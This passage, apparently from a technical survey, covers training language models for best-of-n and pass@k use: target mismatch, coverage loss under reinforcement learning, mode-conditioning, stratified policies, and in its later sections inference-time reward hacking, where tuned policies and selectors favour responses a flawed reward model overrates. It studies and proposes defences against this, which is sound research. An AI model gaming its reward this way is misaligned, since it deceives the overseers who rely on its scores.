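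All of these runs used a target of n = 128 in the formula, even when the evaluation drew 512. Raising the target to the true deployment size reduced the benefit. With m = 64, the lead over plain GRPO at n = 512 fell from 1.52 with a target of 128 to 0.84 with 256 and 0.46 with 512. The researchers conclude that the target controls how strongly training favors the tail and need not equal the deployed n. They attribute the decline to the trade-off between bias and variance in a small group.

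That explanation may be incomplete, because the credits change little between the two extremes. With a normal tail, the share of responses with a positive credit falls only from 6.7% to 5.5%, and the theoretical limit on the bias rises by about 13%. Larger credits also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, and variation between runs may have contributed. The researchers tested no target below 128, so the best target for m = 64 could be lower.

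The light-tuning calculation for transformed rewards gives a rough idea of what a mismatch should cost without sampling noise. If training targets n₁ and deployment draws n₂, the policy achieves this share of the attainable gain in win rate:

√((4n₁ − 1)(4n₂ − 1)) / (2n₁ + 2n₂ − 1).

Except at very small n, a target that is wrong by a factor of 2 keeps about 94% of the gain, a factor of 4 keeps 80%, and a factor of 16 keeps 47%. The reduction is the same whether the target is too high or too low. Sampling noise is a reason to prefer a lower target, because a high target makes training depend on fewer responses.

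Experiments that varied the target agree fairly well with this. On MATH, Ousherovitch and Tewari's model trained for 64 samples gained 7.8 points of pass@64 over ordinary training. Their models trained for 4 and 16 samples gained 4.0 and 6.4 points, so targets 16 and 4 times too low kept about 51% and 82% of the gain. The close match to the formula is partly luck, since the standard errors are about 2 points and the formula describes win rate rather than pass@64. For majority voting, their model trained for 16 votes did best at every number of votes from 1 to 64, though by less than the standard error.

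Walder and Karkhanis found a similar pattern with Gemma 2 on MATH. At eight attempts, the model trained for k = 8 solved 42.6% of problems, and those trained for k = 4, 2 and 1 solved 41.7%, 39.6% and 37.1%. InfAlign's transformations also helped at values of n other than the one they were designed for. Chow and colleagues found that training with 32 samples also improved accuracy at a single sample. A developer who knows n only to within a factor of 2 or 4 can therefore expect most of the benefit.

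*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* removes the need to choose a target. Its objective, TailRL, applies to rewards between 0 and 1 and averages log P(reward > τ) over all thresholds τ in that range. The gradient is the sum of the max@k gradients over all k, each weighted by 1/k. A group of m responses gives an unbiased estimate of this sum up to k = m, so the training budget determines how far into the tail the objective reaches.

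The trainer computes the credits by dividing one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the responses that exceed it. In the earlier group of four, with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the credits after subtracting the mean are 0.283, 0.083, −0.167 and −0.200. For right-or-wrong rewards, the weight on a prompt is (1 − (1 − p)^m)/p. With m = 16, this is about 15 at a success rate of 1% and 2 at 50%. The pass@16 weight at 50% is nearly zero. TailRL therefore keeps improving the model on prompts that pass@16 training would drop. It also needs no assumption about the shape of the tail.

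In a test on locating objects in images, TailRL with 16 samples per image had a higher best-of-1024 score than GRPO with 1,024. Walder and Karkhanis's method matched TailRL's best-of-1024 score at equal training budgets but had a lower average score. In the program-rewriting task, Qwen3-1.7B trained using TailRL with 16 attempts per program reached an average best-of-1024 speedup of 7.7 times. The model trained with GRPO learned to copy its input and reached 0.98 times. The comparison did not include a method trained for a fixed k. TailRL's individual programs were also wrong more often than GRPO's copies.

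## How well n samples cover the possible solutions

Extra samples help only when they differ in ways that affect success. In the program-rewriting task, for example, the GRPO-trained model learned to copy its input, so drawing a thousand samples from it would not help.

### Coverage and variety

Coverage is how much probability a policy gives to the responses, or kinds of response, that could succeed. For one prompt with right-or-wrong answers, coverage is the success rate p. Over many prompts, a policy has good coverage if few of them have a success rate near zero. Varied wording does not by itself provide coverage. A policy that always gives the same wrong derivation, in a hundred different styles, has a pass@n of zero for every n.

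In a constructed example, approach A solves 55% of prompts and approach B solves the other 45%. Nothing in a prompt indicates which approach will work, and the selector recognizes every correct answer. A policy that always uses approach A has the highest possible single-sample accuracy, 55%, but drawing more samples doesn't improve it. A policy that picks either approach with equal probability for each sample has a single-sample accuracy of 50%, and its pass@4 is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75%.

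The standard objective shifts the policy toward approach A. If the reference policy mixes the approaches evenly and tuning can change only the mix, the KL-regularized optimum uses approach A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1/β)). At β = 0.1 this is 73%, and pass@4 is 87%. At β = 0.02 it is 99.3%, and pass@4 falls to 56%, while single-sample accuracy is 4.9 points higher than with the even mix. Maximizing pass@4 instead keeps the mix almost even, with approach A used on 51.7% of attempts.

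### Evidence that reward tuning narrows a policy

Chow and colleagues saw pass@16 fall after standard reinforcement learning on code. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect on a larger scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared untuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions tuned by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, drawing 128 to 1,024 responses per problem on six mathematics benchmarks. The tuned models solved more problems with one attempt, but the untuned models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the untuned 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

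Pass@k in mathematics counts a lucky guess as a success. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solved problems of the 2024 AIME competition. They found valid reasoning on five of six problems for the untuned model and four of six for the tuned one. The curves also crossed in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. Of the 30 AIME problems, the untuned 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once. The tuned model solved 19, all of which the untuned model also solved.

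They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
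| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The standard error of each pass@256 value on Omni-MATH is about 1.6 points, so the change after 150 steps could be noise, but the 5.2-point loss after 450 steps probably isn't. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. The tuned models' pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the untuned model's 69.1%, and on MATH500 all six scored slightly higher than the untuned model. These runs therefore don't support the claim that untuned models overtake tuned ones on every benchmark. Narrowing looks more like a result of continued training than an immediate effect of any reward tuning.

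Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's sampling temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the untuned model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the untuned model's, so the added randomness was not enough to recover the lost solutions. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. That penalty is weak, and stronger ones may have a different effect, but the result shows that a KL term doesn't automatically protect coverage.

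Later studies found the same pattern. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. These pass@64 values equal 20 and 19 out of 30, so if the test set had only 30 problems, the drop is a single problem.

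*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training may narrow the range of problems a model can solve and that prolonged training then widens it. In the runs of Yue and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, however, the loss of coverage grew with training. Both groups used small models and a few thousand training problems, so their results don't rule out a recovery in much longer runs.

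### Why rare solutions disappear

In the two-approach example, the standard objective itself causes the narrowing, because the policy can change only its mix of approaches. If tuning could adjust each response's probability separately, the exact KL-regularized optimum would raise the success rate on every prompt where it was above zero. Zhou (2026) makes this point in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* and concludes that the observed losses come from training on small samples.

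Zhou's account concerns prompts that the untuned model rarely solves, with success rates between about 0.2% and 10%. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight responses contains no correct one 92% of the time. GRPO then gives every response zero credit, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Meanwhile, updates on easier prompts keep changing the shared parameters, and the model may lose the rare solution before training reinforces it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, 2025) describes the same interference, in which learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely.

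To address this, Zhou draws eight responses to each prompt from the untuned model. If at least one is correct, the prompt gets ordinary GRPO training. Otherwise, the trainer replaces the GRPO loss on that prompt with a KL penalty toward the untuned model. With Qwen2.5-7B and three training seeds, this improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large k over ordinary GRPO. The check is noisy, since a prompt the untuned model solves 5% of the time will get eight wrong responses about two-thirds of the time. The method can also only preserve solutions the model already had.

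Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is practically 100%, so further updates on it can't raise pass@256 but still concentrate the policy. They tested this by updating only on problems where all eight responses were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the untuned model's on two hard benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes could lower it.

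This result seems to conflict with Qu and colleagues' finding that pass@k training fails on problems with no successes. The results differ because the pass@k gradient is zero when every response in a group is wrong, while Chen and colleagues gave each wrong response a reward of −1, which pushes probability away from the answers already tried.

They also give the best evidence that reinforcement learning can extend coverage. Some problems that the untuned model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, but more went from solvable to unsolved. Some of these changes must be chance, because a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues analyze that noise separately.

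The training method Bayesian Boundary Gating weights each problem by the expected value of k(1 − p)^(k−1), where k is the number of attempts and p is the chance that one response is correct, estimated from eight responses. With k = 16, the setting used in the paper, the weight is 6 for no correct responses, 2.1 for one and 0.66 for two, and the trainer skips problems with four or more. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, pass@256 was 78.5% both before tuning and after this method, compared with 68.7% after ordinary policy gradients. Pass@1 rose from 28.5% to 37.1%, compared with 39.6% under GRPO. The method mostly prevents losses in pass@256. Its one large gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems out of 30. Stopping a different training method after five epochs instead of 20 recovered 3.7 points of pass@256 on OlympiadBench but lowered pass@1 by 2.2 points.

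Learning from a stronger model can add solutions that the policy would rarely sample on its own. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, had a much higher pass@k than the untuned model at every k measured.

### The limit of independent draws

Even a policy that chooses evenly among types of solution wastes some samples on repeats. With five equally likely types, five independent draws include all five with probability 5!/5⁵, or about 3.8%, and no uneven policy does better, as *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* points out. On average, five draws include 3.4 different types, and it takes 11.4 draws to see all five.

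However, a system rarely needs all the types. If exactly one of five types solves a prompt, five independent draws include that type 67% of the time, while drawing each type once always includes it. With k types and k independent draws, the probability falls toward 63% as k grows. In the two-approach example, two draws from the even mix succeed on 75% of prompts, while one attempt with each approach succeeds on all of them.

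In general, if k policies have success rates p₁, …, p_k on a prompt and we draw one sample from each, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p₁) · … · (1 − p_k). By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, this is at most the probability that k samples from an even mixture of the policies all fail. The two probabilities are equal only when the policies all have the same success rate.

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, show that a policy that is balanced only on average across prompts can do worse than one that is balanced on every prompt. Suppose that in the two-approach example the policy takes approach A on 90% of attempts for half of the prompts and on 10% for the other half, regardless of which approach works. It uses the approaches equally overall, but its pass@4 is 67%, compared with 93.75% for a policy that is balanced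 on every prompt.

They observed this in Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Their training data contained solutions found by depth-first search, which follows one line of moves to its end, and breadth-first search, which advances many lines together. On many puzzles, models trained on the mixture mostly used one algorithm. Splitting the training data evenly between the two algorithms reduced the skew, but the models still strongly favored one on many puzzles.

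### One response from each of several policies

Wu and colleagues' remedy is mode-conditioning, which separates the training data by solution type and either trains a model on each part or marks each part with its own prefix. At inference, the system splits its samples evenly between the models or prefixes. With a separate model for each of the two search algorithms, pass@1024 on Countdown was up to 8% higher than after standard training, and up to 20% higher on puzzles that only one of the algorithms could solve reliably. Splitting the data at random also helped sometimes, but less.

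The same approach worked when the types were the styles of two larger models whose solutions served as training data. On AIME 2025, a mode-conditioned model needed 256 samples to match the pass@1024 of standard training. Where the data had no labels, Wu and colleagues grouped the training examples by the similarity of their gradients, which improved MATH500 results by up to 10%. After later reinforcement learning, the standard and mode-conditioned models had the same pass@1, but the mode-conditioned models were still ahead with two or more samples, even when the reinforcement learning targeted pass@k.

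Mode-conditioning requires the developer to divide the data beforehand, whereas stratified policies learn the division from the pass@k objective. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* keeps one language model frozen and trains five LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that each turn the shared model into a different policy. Each adapter generates one of the five responses. If m of the five are correct, a randomly chosen correct response gets a credit of 1 − m/5 and the other responses get none. An adapter therefore gains most from solving problems that the others miss. The researchers chose this rule over the leave-one-out credit because it gives nonzero credit whenever a group contains both right and wrong responses.

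| Task | Single policy, pass@1 | Stratified, pass@1 | Single policy, pass@5 | Stratified, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 93.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| Knights and knaves (logic) | 56.8% | 39.8% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 40.9% | 34.6% | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| GSM-Symbolic (word problems) | 52.1% | 56.6% | 85.5% | 90.4% |

The additional parameters don't explain the gain on Sudoku. A single adapter with five times the rank, and so as many trainable weights as the five together, stayed at 74.2%. On the logic puzzles it rose to 92.5%, which is within the noise of the stratified method's 93.2%. Five adapters trained separately with the same total compute also did worse on Sudoku than the jointly trained ones. Using each adapter exactly once matters too, because choosing one at random for each response did worse on all four tasks.

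The adapters specialize in different problems. When each gave its most probable answer on Sudoku, 44% of the puzzles were solved by exactly one adapter and only 6% by all five. Each adapter solved a puzzle about 35% of the time with a single draw, but five draws from the best adapter solved at most 48% of the puzzles. An adapter thus tends to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same puzzles.

These tests are small, with models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and, for arithmetic, a tiny network trained from scratch. The gain on Sudoku was about 6 points with three or five adapters but 2.2 points with eight. With the leave-one-out credit, the gain for five adapters was 2.5 points (standard error 1.3). A system that returns a single response would usually do better with the single policy.

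### Covering different trade-offs

Many rewards have several components, such as the separate tests that a program must pass. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, use those components to define useful variety. Their method, VPO, trains the model to write three answers in one response, so that each answer can depend on the ones before it and the draws are no longer independent. The reward for a set S of answers is

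R(S) = E[max over y in S of w · r(y)],

where r(y) lists the component rewards of answer y and w is a random set of weights that sum to one. The trainer draws many weightings, finds the best answer in the set under each, and averages the results.

In a constructed case with two components, answer P earns 1 and 0, answer Q earns 0 and 1, and answer C, a compromise, earns 0.6 and 0.6. Training on the equal average would produce only C, which scores 0.6 while P and Q score 0.5. Under R, {P, Q} has a value of 0.75, two copies of C have 0.6, and {P, Q, C} has 0.76. The best set of two under R is therefore {P, Q}, although a system that selects by the equal average would get 0.5 from that set and 0.6 from C. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best set includes the top answer for every weighting if the set is large enough. Their experiments used three answers and up to five components,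 so the sets may have been too small for this result to apply.

The table lists each method's expected best reward among 30 candidates, under the fixed weighting that the GRPO baseline used in training. The number after each reward is the reward diversity, the average distance between the component rewards of two candidates.

| Task | Untuned model | GRPO | Three answers, fixed weighting | Max@k training | VPO |
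|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (multi-step reading) | 0.423, 0.634 | 0.728, 0.054 | 0.633, 0.814 | 0.802, 0.175 | 0.832, 0.587 |
| Maze | 0.714, 0.905 | 0.432, 0.003 | 0.436, 0.187 | 0.577, 0.671 | 0.593, 1.006 |
| EUREQA (chained clues) | 0.153, 0.171 | 0.236, 0.119 | 0.267, 0.526 | 0.237, 0.140 | 0.279, 0.512 |
| ToolRL (function calls) | 0.123, 0.026 | 0.925, 0.044 | 0.905, 0.308 | 0.954, 0.131 | 0.952, 1.297 |

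VPO had the highest reward among the trained models on three tasks and nearly tied with Bagirov and colleagues' max@k training on function calls. Some of the margins are small. GRPO's best-of-3 reward on MuSiQue was 0.711 in one set of runs and 0.741 in another, so a lead of 0.03 over max@k training could be due to variation between runs. On the maze, the untuned model had a higher best-of-30 reward than any of the trained models, even though VPO's candidates were more diverse.

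On competitive programming problems, the model trained with GRPO did better with one attempt, but the model trained with VPO overtook it as attempts increased. Both models then generated candidates for an evolutionary search, which repeatedly revises earlier programs, on 32 problems that neither had solved in 30 attempts. The VPO model kept solving new problems over 200 rounds, while the GRPO model soon stopped. VPO needs reward components that rank responses differently. On a chat dataset where five components nearly always ranked responses the same way, it did no better than training on a single reward.

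### Rewarding variety directly

A developer could instead add a reward for diversity. This reward gives a training signal even when every response is wrong, whereas pass@k training gives none in that case. However, the developer has to choose a measure of diversity, and the policy can score well on that measure without solving more problems.

The table shows that higher diversity does not always come with a higher best-of-n reward. On MuSiQue, the model that wrote three answers under a fixed weighting had the highest reward diversity but the lowest best-of-30 reward of the trained models shown. On function calls, VPO had ten times the diversity of max@k training but the same reward. On the maze, max@k training raised diversity from GRPO's 0.003 to 0.671 without a diversity term, because varied routes improved the best of the set.

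On the arithmetic task, the study of stratified policies compared them directly with UpSkill, a method that rewards a model when its responses reveal which of several learned skills produced them. Both the stratified policies and the single policy trained for pass@5 had a higher pass@5 than UpSkill. The adapters also developed different preferences among arithmetic operators without any reward for doing so. Three of the five mostly used the same operator, so they would have looked like near duplicates on a measure based on operators. Yet for any two of these three, only 12% to 23% of the problems that either solved with that operator were solved with it by both.

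## When the selector's scores are wrong

In a best-of-n system, the reward model used to train the policy may also pick the final response. If the model overrates a response, training makes that response more probable, and selection then favors it when it appears among the n samples. Rewards designed for best-of-n may make this worse because they concentrate training on the highest-scoring responses, which tend to include the overrated ones.

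### One error exploited twice

A constructed example shows how the two steps combine. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all the others. These responses have a true quality of zero, and every other response has a true quality equal to its rank. The table compares the reference policy with the KL-regularized optima for three rewards, all at a divergence of about 0.19.

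| Training reward | Flawed, one sample | Flawed, best of 16 | True quality, one sample | True quality, best of 4 | True quality, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 1.0% | 15% | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Logarithm, log u | 2.0% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Plain rank, u | 2.5% | 33% | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Exponential, e^(10u) | 5.6% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

All three rewards improve a single response. If the selector were accurate, best-of-4 quality would be 0.80 for the reference policy, 0.89 for the logarithm, 0.90 for the plain rank and 0.92 for the exponential. With the flawed selector, the exponential has the lowest best-of-4 quality of the four, although its shape suits n = 4. At n = 16, the reference policy does better than every tuned one.

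The KL penalty limits this effect but doesn't remove it. At a divergence of 0.19, a policy can produce the flaw at most about 12% of the time, but best-of-16 applied to a policy at that limit would return it 87% of the time.

The example is unfavorable to tuning because it puts every error at the top of the ranking. If bad responses were spread evenly over the ranks, selection would not favor them. The example also makes the flaw fairly common. If the flaw affected one response in 10,000, best-of-16 from the policy tuned with e^(10u) would return it only about 1% of the time.

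### When more samples lower true quality

Selection can cause this harm without any tuning. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. Past a setting they call the hacking threshold, the proxy reward, which the system can compute, keeps rising while the true reward, which it is meant to improve, falls.

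In the example, best-of-n from the reference policy has a true quality of

(n/(n + 1)) · 0.99^(n+1).

This peaks at 0.814 for n = 9 and n = 10, then falls to 0.27 at n = 128. With a flaw rate of α, the peak is at about n = 1/√α, so if flaws are 100 times rarer, the peak comes at about ten times as many samples.

Tuning on the same scores lowers the n at which quality peaks. Best-of-n from a policy that perfectly imitates best-of-4 is the same as best-of-4n from the reference policy, so if quality peaks at n = 8 for the reference policy, it peaks at n = 2 for the tuned one. A developer who chose n before tuning would therefore need to choose it again afterwards.

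Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows the true reward, as n grows, to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem applies to best-of-n if no two responses tie and the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed. Converting the scores to ranks makes them uniform.

The claim that the true reward changes direction at most once for any bounded, non-negative true reward is too general. Suppose that responses are good if their proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.99, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good response 63% of the time at n = 3, 29% at n = 25 and 63% again at n = 100. For best-of-n, the claim holds if true quality, plotted against proxy rank, changes direction at most once. A developer who doesn't know the shape of this curve should measure true quality at several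 values of n.

### Hedging the selection

Khalaf and colleagues use the word hedging for choosing a selection strength that stops at the threshold. For best-of-n, their algorithm HedgeTune solves

∫₀¹ R(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

where R(u) is the true reward at proxy rank u. The left side is the derivative of the selected response's expected true reward with respect to n.

Another way to hedge is soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. According to Khalaf and colleagues, the best λ is the one at which proxy rank and true reward are no longer correlated among the returned responses. They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL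 divergence is within 0.007 of the optimal policy's at the same expected proxy reward.

The first hedging experiment used 60,000 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to a single summarization prompt. The true reward was set equal to the proxy, except among the top-scored responses, where it fell as the proxy rose. When the two disagreed on only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ had an expected true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onward. This confirms the calculation but gives little evidence of how often real reward models fail this way.

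In a second test, which used learned proxies, Khalaf and colleagues treated AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. As proxies, they trained much smaller Pythia models on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preference judgements, corrupting 25% of the labels in some runs. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell, hedging recovered the peak. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting ignored the proxy and returned an ordinary sample.

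HedgeTune needs true scores for a calibration sample. These could come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune also fits one setting to a whole calibration set, but the best setting may differ between prompts.

### Coverage and reward-model error

How good could any selection method be with an imperfect reward model? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer this for a single prompt. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the reference policy's responses. Let π* be a better policy used for comparison, and measure coverage by

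C = E[π*(y)/π₀(y)], with y drawn from π*.

C is small when the reference policy often produces the responses that π* favors. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there are cases in which its true reward falls short of π*'s by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

More computation cannot remove this gap, because it comes from the error in the reward model.

For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the gap by a constant times

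C · log(1/ε)/n + √(n · ε²),

provided n is large enough relative to C. The first term falls as n grows, because a good response is more likely to be among the samples. The second term rises. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so it can multiply the mean squared error by up to n. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss really does grow as √n · ε.

With the best choice of n, the bound on the gap is about (C · ε²)^(1/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor. If C = 10 and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.02, while the unavoidable gap is of order 0.003. Best-of-n is not optimal in general, because in some cases it cannot do better than ε^(2/3) for any n. It is nearly optimal when the largest ratio π*(y)/π₀(y), not just the average, is small and n is chosen to match.

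That condition fits tasks with right and wrong answers. If π* returns only correct responses, in their original proportions, and the reference policy succeeds with probability p, the ratio is 1/p for every correct response, so the average and the maximum are equal. Raising the success rate from 1% to 4% cuts C from 100 to 25 and, if ε stays the same, halves the unavoidable gap.

Tuning on the proxy may change ε, because the error is now measured over the tuned policy's responses. At a divergence of 0.19, tuning with e^(10u) makes the top-ranked responses about six times as likely. If the best responses and the errors are both among those top-ranked responses, C falls sixfold, ε² rises sixfold, and the bound √(C · ε²) stays the same. In that worst case, tuning reduces the number of samples needed but doesn't raise the quality they can reach.

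### A more cautious selector

Huang and colleagues propose a different selection method, InferenceTimePessimism. It gives each response a weight of max(0, score − λ)/β relative to the reference policy, where λ makes the weights average to one. Above λ, the weight rises linearly with the score, whereas under the KL-regularized optimum it rises exponentially. These weights are the exact solution when the penalty is the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio. The method estimates λ from n samples, then randomly accepts or rejects candidates according to their weights.

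For a fixed β, the guarantee does not get worse as n grows, and with the right β it matches the unavoidable gap up to a constant factor. But the right β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know. Huang and colleagues note that the KL-regularized optimum can fail to reach this guarantee whatever β is used.

They compared the two methods on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of the MMLU exam benchmark, and MATH. They used Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the policy and four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters as selectors. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the untuned policy's single responses, first for best-of-8,192 and then for the pessimistic method.

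| Task | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma-RM, 2B | Llama-RM, 3B | Armo-RM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6, 0.9 | 4.1, 5.6 | 12.1, 12.0 | 13.1, 12.4 |
| MMLU | −5.6, −0.7 | 7.6, 14.3 | 25.4, 24.5 | 16.2, 21.1 |
| MATH | 3.3, 3.4 | 15.4, 18.4 | 41.7, 41.5 | 21.7, 26.7 |

The uncertainty is about 1 point on GSM8K, 4 on MATH and 5 to 6 on MMLU, so many of the differences between the methods could be noise. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method, which used its best β while best-of-n used a fixed, very large n. The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice of method. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K rose with n, then fell below that of a single response. With the two strongest, drawing 8,192 samples still helped on all three tasks.

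### Sample count and temperature on MATH

Chow and colleagues also measured separately whether the samples included a correct answer and whether the selector chose one, using Gemma 2B on MATH. Pass@n, which counts a success if any of the n samples matches the true answer, rose with n at every sampling temperature. Higher temperatures spread probability more evenly over the possible next tokens.

With the learned verifier, accuracy generally fell as n grew. It fell faster at higher temperatures but rose at very low ones. The best results came at moderate n. Even so, the model was more accurate at temperature 1 with 32 samples than with one, so selection can still help when accuracy declines with n.

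Pass@n rose throughout, so correct answers were still among the samples, and the decline must come from the verifier's choices. Chow and colleagues suggest that high temperatures produce more bad solutions and that the verifier sometimes ranks one of them first. As n grows, best-of-n accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among the solutions the verifier scores highest. A verifier can therefore be accurate on typical solutions and still fail at large n.

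The best temperature therefore depends on the selector. When the selector had the true answer, the best temperature rose with n, because more varied attempts were more likely to include a correct one. With the learned verifier, lower temperatures generally did better. Easy problems did best at low temperature for almost any n, while hard ones needed both a higher temperature and more samples. A tuning method that makes a policy's attempts more varied may similarly raise pass@n but lower the accuracy of the selected answer.

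### What calibration can correct

Calibration replaces raw scores with ranks, which protects training against extreme scores. Suppose that in the first example the ordinary responses have raw rewards between 0 and 1, and the flawed 1% have a reward of 5. With β = 0.44, the KL-regularized optimum for the raw reward would produce the flaw more than 99% of the time. With the plain rank as the reward, the optimum would produce it 2.5% of the time, because no response can rank above 1.

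Calibration preserves the reward model's ordering, including its errors, so flawed responses with the highest scores also get the highest ranks. Best-of-n therefore picks the same winner from exact ranks as from raw scores. A steep transformation such as e^(10u) restores some of the incentive to seek the top ranks.

Balashankar and colleagues tested whether calibration helps when a reward model's training data contains a misleading phrase. They started the preferred responses with "Sure" in the helpfulness training data and with a refusal in the harmlessness training data. In the test data, they added the phrase to the responses that people had not preferred, so a reward model that relied on it would choose wrongly. The calibrated reward models were more accurate than the uncalibrated ones.

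This result needs explaining, because accuracy on a pair depends only on the order of the two scores, which exact calibration preserves. Estimating ranks from a limited sample may have turned some wrong choices into ties, which may count as half correct, or the models may have been trained differently. The experiment also measured the accuracy of reward models, not the quality of a policy tuned on them or of its best-of-n output. It is therefore weak evidence that calibration protects a system that selects with the same flawed scores.

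### Training on the selector's mistakes

If true rewards are available during training, the policy can learn from the selector's errors. Chow and colleagues' BoN-RL-V scores the verifier's choice against the true answer, so training makes a wrong choice less likely.

At higher temperatures, where the verifier performed worst, BoN-RL-V lost less accuracy than the untuned model. This supports the claim that the policy learned to avoid at least some responses that the verifier overrates. This protection seems specific to the verifier used in training, so a developer who later replaced that verifier could lose some of the benefit.

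In dialogue, where no program can check the answers, the nearest equivalent would be to have a more reliable judge score the selected responses during training, while a reward model that takes less compute does the selecting. The judge would also make errors, but the policy would gain from an overrated response only if both models overrated it.

### Which gains had an independent check

A policy that exploits its reward model will look better when the same model evaluates it. The main results in this field differ in how far they avoid this problem.

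| Reported gain | Selector at evaluation | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| InfAlign, best-of-n win rate | Not specified | PaLM-2 M, a larger model than the training reward model |
| TEA, best-of-n reward | Training reward model | Same reward model, with a separate judge for some comparisons |
| BoN-RL-V, accuracy on MATH | Learned verifier | True answers |
| BoN-RL-S and BoN-RLB(P), pass@n | True answers or unit tests | The same answers or tests |
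| PKPO, pass@k | True answers or unit tests | The same answers or tests |

BoN-RL-V has the cleanest test of selection with an imperfect scorer, because it checks the verifier's choices against the true answers. The pass@k results reliably measure whether a correct solution appears among the samples, apart from gaps in the unit tests, but they don't measure selector error.

InfAlign's judge, PaLM-2 M, is only partly independent of the reward model, because both learned from the same preference data. It is also unclear which model picked the best of the n responses. If the training reward model picked them and PaLM-2 M only compared the winners, the win rate reflects the damage from selector error. If PaLM-2 M did both, the test shows that the tuned policy produces better candidates by the judge's standard, but not that the training reward model would pick them.

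TEA's separate judge compared responses after selection, and its preference for TEA over the strongest baseline was within chance. Comparing them at that point is the right way to look for this problem. In the example at the start of this section, the policy tuned on the plain rank produced the flaw in 2.5% of single responses and 33% of best-of-16 responses, so a judge that scored only single responses would miss most of the harm.
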